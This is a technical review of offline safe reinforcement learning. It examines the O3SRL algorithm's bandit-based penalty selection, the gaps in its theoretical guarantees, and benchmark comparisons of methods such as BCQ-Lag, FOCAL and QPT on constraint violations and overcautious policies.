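The practical version restricts λ to K fixed values, called arms, and chooses among them with the EXP3 algorithm. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire (2002) describe a gambler who repeatedly picks one of K slot machines. They make no statistical assumptions about the payoffs, so an opponent could be setting them. EXP3 resembles Freund and Schapire's earlier weighting rule, except that the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. Auer and colleagues also prove that their algorithm approaches the minimax payoff of an unknown repeated game, which makes it a natural candidate for choosing λ.

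One round of O3SRL goes as follows.

1. Draw a penalty λ from the current probabilities p.
2. Relabel the log with λ, train a policy on it and obtain an estimate of L.
3. Turn the estimate into a loss ℓ, which is low when L is high because the penalty player wants a high L.
4. Multiply the weight of the drawn arm by e^{−ηℓ/p(λ)}, leave the other weights alone and rescale them all to sum to 1.

Dividing the loss by p(λ), as described in the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), compensates for some arms being chosen rarely. An arm with probability 0.1 is assigned ten times its loss in about a tenth of the rounds, so its estimated loss is correct on average.

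The second theorem bounds the equilibrium error of this version by a quantity of the order of

ε_RL(n) + √(K/T) + 1/K.

The three terms are the offline learner's error, the regret of EXP3 and the error from using only K penalty values, or arms. More arms reduce the third term but increase the second. Letting K grow like T^{1/3} balances these two terms. Halving their sum then takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for a no-regret rule over continuous penalties. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.99, the constants in the appendix give about 4 for the second term and 20 for the third. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100, so the bound is loose.

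The experiments simplify the algorithm further by taking only ten gradient steps per round, starting from the previous policy, before drawing a new arm. After 100,000 steps, O3SRL returns the last policy, because storing one policy per round would take too much memory. The theorems cover the average over rounds and assume a nearly optimal policy in each, so they don't apply to this version. Small gradient steps may stop the last policy from jumping between extremes like F and S, but Chemingui and colleagues don't prove this.

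### The policy sees the arm first

The second theorem also has its own problem, because O3SRL does not meet an assumption of EXP3's guarantee. The guarantee compares the arms EXP3 drew with the best fixed arm, on payoffs that the opponent sets before each draw. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) distinguishes oblivious opponents, who fix all payoffs in advance, from adaptive ones, who react to earlier draws. In O3SRL, the policy also reacts to the current draw, because the learner trains it on the penalty EXP3 has just picked.

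Suppose the arms for the F and S example are 0, 7.5, 15, 22.5 and 30, and the learner always finds the best response.

| Penalty drawn | Best response | Lagrangian that EXP3 sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | 2 |
| 7.5 | F | 3.5 |
| 15 | S | 4.5 |
| 22.5 | S | 3.75 |
| 30 | S | 3 |

Each arm always gives the same result, so with enough rounds EXP3 settles on a penalty of 15. The policy player then plays S in almost every round, at a main cost of 6 instead of 4.67. Against S, a penalty of zero would have given the penalty player 6, so it keeps losing 1.5 per round compared with the best fixed penalty. EXP3's feedback doesn't reveal this loss, because the policy player switches to F whenever the penalty is zero.

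A finer grid doesn't solve this. Unless two arms tie exactly, one arm has the highest Lagrangian, and after enough rounds the policy player gives the same reply to that arm nearly every time. The equilibrium error therefore stays above 1.3 in this example, instead of shrinking like 1/K as it should under the theorem.

The simplified version may behave better. Ten gradient steps barely change the policy, so it responds only slightly to the current draw, which is closer to what EXP3 assumes. The simplified version would then resemble the algorithm of Hong and colleagues, where the policy changes gradually and the penalty player reacts to it.

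### Where the bandit gets its payoff

A standard bandit algorithm receives the payoff of each option it tries. In O3SRL, the payoff is the Lagrangian of a policy that nobody has run, so estimating it is still off-policy evaluation. The theorem assumes that the offline learner returns an unbiased estimate of this payoff along with its policy. Chemingui and colleagues don't say how the simplified version obtains the estimate, although they have published their code.

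The obvious candidate is the critic, the Q-function trained alongside the policy. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) compared critics' estimates with the true values of 256 policies on each of its simulated control tasks. The critics overestimated the policies' values on every task. On the humanoid tasks, the method that optimised freely against its critic had the worst policy, although its critic's estimates made it appear the best. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE on the same data greatly reduced the overestimation. O3SRL therefore removes a step that made these estimates more accurate. The bias is probably milder for its main learner, TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions, since Paine and colleagues found less overestimation for methods of that kind.

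This bias could increase or reduce safety. If the critic understates every constraint cost by 0.05, it understates L by 1.5 at a penalty of 30 and not at all at a penalty of zero. The bandit then underestimates how useful high penalties are and draws them too rarely. But policies trained with low penalties may differ most from the data, and if the critic understates their main costs most, the bandit will favour high penalties instead.

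Ten gradient steps are also hardly enough for a critic to learn the values under a new penalty. Its estimates will mostly reflect the average of recent penalties, so the arms EXP3 draws may all receive similar scores.

### Can any cap on the penalty work?

Chemingui and colleagues say that restricting λ to the range from 0 to C leaves the problem unchanged for any positive C. They argue from complementary slackness, which means that at the optimum either the multiplier is zero or the constraint cost is exactly at its limit. In the F and S example, the best mixture has G = 0.1, exactly at the limit, so its Lagrangian is 4.67 whatever the penalty. By their argument, the same mixture with a penalty of 1 is also a solution.

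This checks only one player. At an equilibrium, the policy player must also be unable to do better, but at λ = 1 it can improve by switching to F, whose Lagrangian is 2.2. A cap of 5 also fails, like every cap below 13.33 in the 2019 game, because F breaks the limit but is still the best response to every permitted penalty.

Their tests also contradict the claim. With C = 2, the average cost exceeded the limit in five of eight simulated robot tasks. It reached 13 times the limit in DroneCircle, where a drone flies in a circle inside a safe zone. With C = 5 or C = 10, the average cost stayed within the limit in all eight tasks. The higher cap reduced performance in several tasks. In DroneCircle, performance fell from 0.49 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the lowest achievable return and 1 is the highest.

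A cap of 5 can work across these tasks partly because Chemingui and colleagues clip each dataset's rewards at the 99th percentile of their absolute values and scale them to at most 0.9 per step. If a violation has a cost of 1, a penalty of 5 outweighs the reward from several steps. It might still be too small in a task where one violation lets the agent earn much more reward over the rest of the episode.

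### What the ablations show

The number of arms made little difference. With two, five or ten arms, the average cost stayed within the limit in all six tasks tested, and the rewards differed by at most 0.09. Two arms can be enough if the policy changes slowly, because the policy then responds to the average penalty, and drawing penalties of 0 and 5 can produce any average between them. The 1/K term in the theorem is probably too pessimistic for this version.

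Costs also stayed within the limit in all four tasks tested when implicit Q-learning, another offline learner, replaced TD3+BC, but rewards were 0.03 to 0.08 lower. The number of gradient steps per round mattered more. With 100 steps instead of ten, the average cost rose to almost five times the limit in DroneCircle and almost four times the limit in DroneRun.

The comparison with fixed penalties covers only DroneCircle. The table shows reward followed by cost, with cost as a multiple of the limit.

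| Cost limit | Middle penalty, fixed | Second-highest penalty, fixed | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55, 2.47 | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.75, 2.80 | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.82, 1.88 | 0.52, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

O3SRL beat the best permitted fixed penalty at every limit, but the margin was clear only at the loosest one. Chemingui and colleagues object that searching over fixed penalties takes too much computation and that choosing one would require a simulator. The first objection is weak when there are only five penalties to try, since one training run takes about 20 minutes. The second is right, but it also applies to O3SRL, since they judged its cap and number of gradient steps by running the resulting policies in the simulator.

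The most revealing test compares two lists of penalties. With one list, which had five evenly spaced values from 0 to 5, raising the cost limit from 5 to 40 changed the reward by at most 0.01 in three of four tasks. In DroneCircle, the policy's average cost was 0.00 at every limit. A working penalty player should have lowered the penalty towards zero and let the policy take more risk.

The default list instead places its middle values closer to zero as the limit rises, multiplying them by (5/τ)^0.3. With this list, the DroneCircle reward rose from 0.49 to 0.65. Chemingui and colleagues present these results as evidence that O3SRL adapts to different limits, but much of the adaptation seems to come from this formula. When episodes have a fixed length, the term (1 − γ)τ adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect which one is best. With evenly spaced penalties, the limit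 can therefore influence the policy mainly through the arm probabilities, and the results suggest that these hardly changed with the limit. A bandit that drew arms at random would produce a similar pattern. The results don't prove that EXP3 learned nothing, especially with three training runs per setting. Plots of the arm probabilities during training would help settle the question.

### No estimate to check before deployment

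The 2019 algorithm reports an estimated constraint cost and an estimated duality gap. O3SRL reports neither and stops after a fixed number of steps. The bandit's payoff can't replace them because it combines the main cost and the constraint cost into one number. For example, at λ = 5, F breaks the limit badly but has a Lagrangian of 3, the same as a policy that meets the limit with a main cost of 3 and a constraint cost of exactly 0.1.

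This matters even where the average results are good. In DroneRun, the average cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, one run must have produced a policy at about twice the limit, and the other two must have had costs at or near zero. A designer without a simulator would have had a one-in-three chance of deploying the unsafe policy, and O3SRL would have given no warning.

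As with PDOCRL, a designer could restore part of the check by running FQE once on the final policy with held-out episodes. Estimating the duality gap would take a few more runs, including a search for the best response to the average penalty.

But FQE has its own settings, such as the network's size and the learning rate. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the tool for choosing between policies also needs tuning. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) adds that there is no obvious reason to expect tuning FQE to be easier than choosing between policies, and derives four methods for choosing FQE's settings. A simpler precaution is to run FQE with several reasonable settings and compare the highest estimated constraint cost with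 the limit, although the estimates may all share the same bias.

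## Constraint violations and excess caution on shared benchmarks

O3SRL's results come from a public benchmark that many recent methods also use, so we can compare its scores with theirs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released it under the name DSRL. It has 38 tasks in three families of simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium has 21 tasks. In 16 of them a point or car robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes boxes or circles among hazards. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot moves forward under a speed limit.
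- Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight shorter tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or ant-like robot runs down a corridor or round a circle.
- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic.

To produce the logs, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe learning algorithms on each task under many different cost limits. They pooled the episodes and removed some wherever many had nearly the same reward and cost, which left about 75,000. Each log therefore ranges from slow, safe episodes to fast, unsafe ones, and is more varied than most real logs would be.

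The benchmark maximises reward, so a high reward here corresponds to a low main cost C. It scores a policy on two numbers:

normalised reward = (reward − lowest in the data) / (highest in the data − lowest in the data), and

normalised cost = cost / limit,

with a small constant added to both parts of the second fraction in case the limit is zero. Both use undiscounted totals per episode. A policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1.

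The reward scale makes excess caution hard to judge. A score of 1 matches the best episode in the data, which may have exceeded the limit, so the best permitted policy's score is unknown and often below 1. A safe policy with a reward of 0.3 could be far too cautious or close to the best the limit allows.

### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag are the methods in DSRL that most resemble the 2019 game. Each adds a multiplier on the constraint cost to an existing offline learner, BCQ or BEAR, that keeps the policy close to the logged actions. BCQ picks among actions proposed by a generative model of the log, and BEAR penalises a policy whose actions the log doesn't support.

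A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, sets this multiplier. If e is the estimated excess over the limit, then

λ = K_P e + K_I (sum of all past e) + K_D (latest change in e),

with negative values replaced by zero. Liu and colleagues use 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001 for the three constants. Suppose the estimated cost is 10 over the limit for 100 updates. The first term is then 1, the second has grown to 3 and the third is 0. When the cost returns to the limit, the first term vanishes and the second stays at 3. The second term is a ledger of past violations, like the running total in the 2019 game. The first reacts at once, which helps to damp the swings.

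Unlike the 2019 algorithm, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag as Liu and colleagues describe them have no FQE, no averaging over policies and no gap test. Both methods update the policy and the multiplier together for a fixed 100,000 or 200,000 gradient steps, so the multiplier depends on a cost critic that is still being trained.

The scores of these two methods are therefore weak evidence about the 2019 algorithm. Liu and colleagues cite it but leave it out of their library, and the later comparisons described below also omit it. It is untested on DSRL, and running it there would require adapting it to continuous controls. The version that Xu and colleagues adapted this way diverged on all three of their robots.

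### The scores from 2023

Liu and colleagues trained every method at three cost limits (20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere) with three random seeds each, and ran each policy for 20 episodes. The table shows average reward followed by average cost. CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, is a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired reward and cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
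|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Imitation of safe episodes (BC-Safe) | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |

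On average, BCQ-Lag was about as unsafe as simply imitating all the logged data, although it earned more reward. BEAR-Lag and CPQ (the method that treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe) broke the limits in the first two families and earned almost no reward in MetaDrive. On AntVelocity, both had zero cost and so count as safe under the benchmark's rule, but their reward was −1.01, which is below the worst episode in the data by more than the gap between the worst and best episodes.

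A few extreme results can distort an average over tasks. BCQ-Lag's cost on HalfCheetahVelocity was 18 times the limit, and without that task its Safety-Gymnasium average drops from 3.29 to 2.55. Averaging over limits can hide a violation. If a policy's cost is 15 at every limit, it scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, so the method passes even though its cost exceeds the strictest limit by half.

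### Reruns at a limit of 5

Later papers usually test one strict limit instead. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares O3SRL with eight other methods on the Bullet tasks, using a limit of 5, three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. Three of the methods are newer than the 2023 benchmark: CCAC gives the policy the limit as an input, CAPS switches between trained policies, and FISOR tries to avoid violations altogether.

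| Method | Tasks over the limit, of 8 | Highest cost on any task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 7 | 30.17 | 0.46 |
| COptiDICE | 7 | 17.40 | 0.55 |
| BC-Safe | 7 | 4.72 | 0.46 |
| CDT | 6 | 6.59 | 0.61 |
| CCAC | 4 | 24.57 | 0.59 |
| CPQ | 3 | 2.35 | 0.30 |
| CAPS | 2 | 5.70 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | 2 | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| O3SRL | 0 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

CPQ met the limit on five tasks, but on three of those its reward was 0.03, 0.00 and −0.21. O3SRL was the only method whose average cost was under the limit on every task, and its average reward was higher than that of the three methods that came closest to doing the same. On seven other tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six and exceeded it on PointCircle1, with a normalized cost of 1.31.

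Comparing these figures with those from 2023 shows how little some methods respond to the limit. If a policy's actual cost is the same whatever limit the designer sets, its normalised cost at a limit of 5 should be 3.43 times the average at limits of 10, 20 and 40. If the policy instead always overshoots its limit by the same proportion, its normalised cost should be the same at every limit. COptiDICE's results match the first prediction very closely.

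| Task | Average over three limits, 2023 | Predicted at 5 if the limit has no effect | Measured at 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 3.52 | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| CarRun | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DroneRun | 4.15 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| AntRun | 0.94 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| BallCircle | 2.61 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| CarCircle | 3.14 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| DroneCircle | 1.02 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| AntCircle | 5.04 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

COptiDICE's rewards also hardly changed. It appears to have learned nearly the same policy at every limit, so the constraint had almost no effect. BEAR-Lag's average over the eight tasks fits the same pattern, with a predicted cost of 13.0 and a measured one of 14.5, though individual tasks fit less well.

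### FOCAL, QPT and PDOCRL

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, which trains a hazard critic to predict future violations. On logged steps that look safe, the policy learns to raise reward while staying close to the logged action. On steps that look unsafe, it learns to reduce the hazard. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic predicts are unsafe, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. Training does not use the cost limit.

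FOCAL's average cost was under the limit on all 26 tasks, with limits of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. On ten of them its average cost was exactly zero, so it used none of what the limit allowed. Among the older methods, BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on 25 tasks, COptiDICE on 24 and CPQ on 14. On the 12 tasks where CPQ stayed within the limit, its reward was never above zero.

Such results depend on which tasks are tested. FISOR also met the limit on all 26 tasks, but those tasks exclude the circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. In O3SRL's tests at the same limit of 10, FISOR's cost was 15 times the limit on PointCircle1 and 18 times on PointCircle2.

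*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all 38 tasks with a cost limit of 10. Its method, QPT, adds reward and cost critics to a sequence model like CDT and also uses them to select actions when the policy runs. QPT's average cost was under the limit on every task, and its average reward in MetaDrive was 0.71, against 0.42 for CDT.

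These scores are probably too favourable, because Hu and colleagues evaluated their configurations and reported the one with the highest reward among those with a cost below 1. This requires a simulator and favours configurations that happened to fall just under the limit. Thirteen of QPT's 38 costs lie between 0.90 and 0.99, and none is higher. The main table has no standard deviations, so we can't tell how often a new run would exceed the limit. QPT also counts as safe on CarButton2 with a cost of 0.99 and a reward of −0.33, which is poor on both measures.

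PDOCRL has been tested less. Ko and colleagues tested it on Bullet tasks and call it competitive with BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ, CDT and COptiDICE. Its average cost over eight tasks was low, but it may still have exceeded the cost limit on some of them.

### The same method with different scores

Published scores for the same method can differ widely, even at the same cost limit. On CarRun with a limit of 5, CPQ's cost is 0.20 in the O3SRL comparison and 10.49 in the FOCAL comparison. The standard deviation is 0.18 in both, so random seeds can't explain the difference. Both papers used the implementation from the benchmark's library, so the difference probably comes from an unreported setting.

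Reused numbers add to the confusion. Hu and colleagues say they ran the baselines themselves, but their scores for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE on the four button-pressing tasks match the 2023 averages to every printed digit. Those averages come from limits of 20, 40 and 80. Several other baseline scores match the FOCAL paper's exactly, which suggests a common source. The effect can be large, as with BCQ-Lag on CarButton1, where the cost is 1.63 in the QPT comparison and 6.68 in the FOCAL comparison, supposedly at the same limit of 10.

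Small differences between methods in these tables therefore mean little. The broad pattern, that BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE usually violate strict limits, is more reliable.

### One bad run in three

An average over three seeds can be under the limit even when one of the three policies is far above it, as with O3SRL on DroneRun. This can be inferred from the standard deviation, which is 1.73 times the mean. That is the largest ratio possible for three non-negative numbers, and it occurs only when two of them are zero.

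Other entries in the O3SRL comparison have the same ratio of deviation to mean. CPQ's cost on BallCircle, 1.11 with a deviation of 1.92, implies one policy at about 3.3 times the limit and two at zero. CCAC's cost on the same task, 10.19 with a deviation of 17.65, implies one at about 31 times the limit. So O3SRL on DroneRun and CPQ on BallCircle each had one unsafe policy out of three, but only O3SRL's result counts as a success.

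FOCAL's results need the same caution. On CarGoal2, its mean cost of 0.65 with a deviation of 1.10 implies that one policy's cost was about 1.9 times the limit. The published means and deviations on four other tasks (CarButton2 and three in MetaDrive) also imply that at least one run per task exceeded the limit. At least five of the 78 policies behind FOCAL's perfect record were therefore unsafe by the benchmark's rule.

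More seeds would help. The O3SRL paper also reports results for six seeds, where DroneRun's average cost is 0.74 with a deviation of 0.67, so at least one run again exceeded the limit. These six runs can't include the original three, although the paper describes them as those three plus three more. On DroneCircle, the original three costs add up to about 0.69, while the six average 0.02 and so add up to only 0.12. The original seeds must have produced different policies the second time.

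O3SRL's results on DroneRun are also sensitive to its settings. Its average cost exceeded the limit with four of the five alternative settings tested at this limit, including evenly spaced penalties and an update after every gradient step.

### Are biased cost estimates to blame?

Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in the estimated costs. If the critic underestimates costs, the penalty is negligible and the policy takes too much risk, while overestimates make the policy overly cautious.

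The explanation is plausible and would account for the trouble at strict limits. Suppose the critic underestimates every policy's cost by 6. With a limit of 5, a policy with a true cost of 11, 2.2 times the limit, appears to comply. If the critic instead overestimates every cost by 6, no policy can appear to comply, so the multiplier keeps growing until reward hardly matters. With a limit of 80, the same errors shift the permitted cost by less than 8%.

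But Liu and colleagues didn't measure the errors, and their evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from the circle tasks, which are defined almost identically in two of the simulator families. Several methods had more trouble in Safety-Gymnasium, where episodes are longer. CPQ's cost for the car robot was 2.29 and 2.69 on the two versions there, compared with 0.33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. This fits the expectation that estimation errors grow with episode length, although the simulators also differ in other ways.

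In another test, they relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost episodes with low costs and high rewards. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's cost then rose sharply and its reward fell. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the cost estimates, but it also changed the rewards.

The only direct measurements come from the FOCAL paper and concern a hazard critic, which predicts whether a violation will follow rather than how much cost will accumulate. On three tasks, the critic approved the action in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation and rejected it in 22% to 32% of the steps that were not. The same critic can therefore be too optimistic in some states and too pessimistic in others, which a single upward or downward bias doesn't capture.

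Some results suggest other causes. BC-Safe exceeded the limit of 5 on seven of eight tasks, even though it estimates no costs and copies only safe episodes. Its violations must therefore come from imperfect imitation, perhaps because few logged episodes meet such a strict limit. In an ablation of FOCAL, the researchers kept the critics and changed only how the policy learns from them. With the more common method, which imitates logged actions weighted by their estimated advantage, the cost rose above the limit at several points during training on the two tasks shown. The cost stayed below the limit with FOCAL's own objective.

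A modest bias also can't easily explain COptiDICE's insensitivity to the limit. On AntCircle, its actual cost was about 87 per episode when the limit was 5. Either its estimates were far off, or the estimated weights met the limit but the policy trained to imitate them didn't.

The data can also cause excess caution. When FOCAL learned only from the 20% of episodes with the lowest costs, its reward on HopperVelocity fell from 0.83 to 0.27, with a cost of zero both times. The critic had fewer examples near the boundary of unsafe behavior, and the policy had fewer fast episodes to copy. The test can't separate these two effects.

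Design choices can bias the estimates in a known direction. QPT and FOCAL both train pairs of critics and use the lower of the two reward estimates to guard against overestimation. For costs, QPT also uses the lower estimate in its training targets, which is optimistic, while FOCAL uses the higher estimate of hazard. If the two errors are independent and normal, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low. QPT's good safety scores don't show that this bias is harmless, since the choice of configurations could have compensated for it.

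Errors in the cost estimates very likely contribute to both failures, but these results don't show how much. An easy, direct test would be to compare the critic's estimate of each final policy's cost with the cost measured in a simulator. Running FQE on the same policies would also show whether the separate evaluation in the 2019 algorithm makes a difference.

### Scores that need a simulator

Every cost in these comparisons was measured by running the finished policy in the simulator, usually for 20 episodes per seed, which a designer who has only a log can't do. DSRL scores are some evidence of which methods tend to work on varied logs from simulated robots and cars, but a designer can't use them to certify a policy trained on another log, or even to identify which of three training runs produced the unsafe policy.
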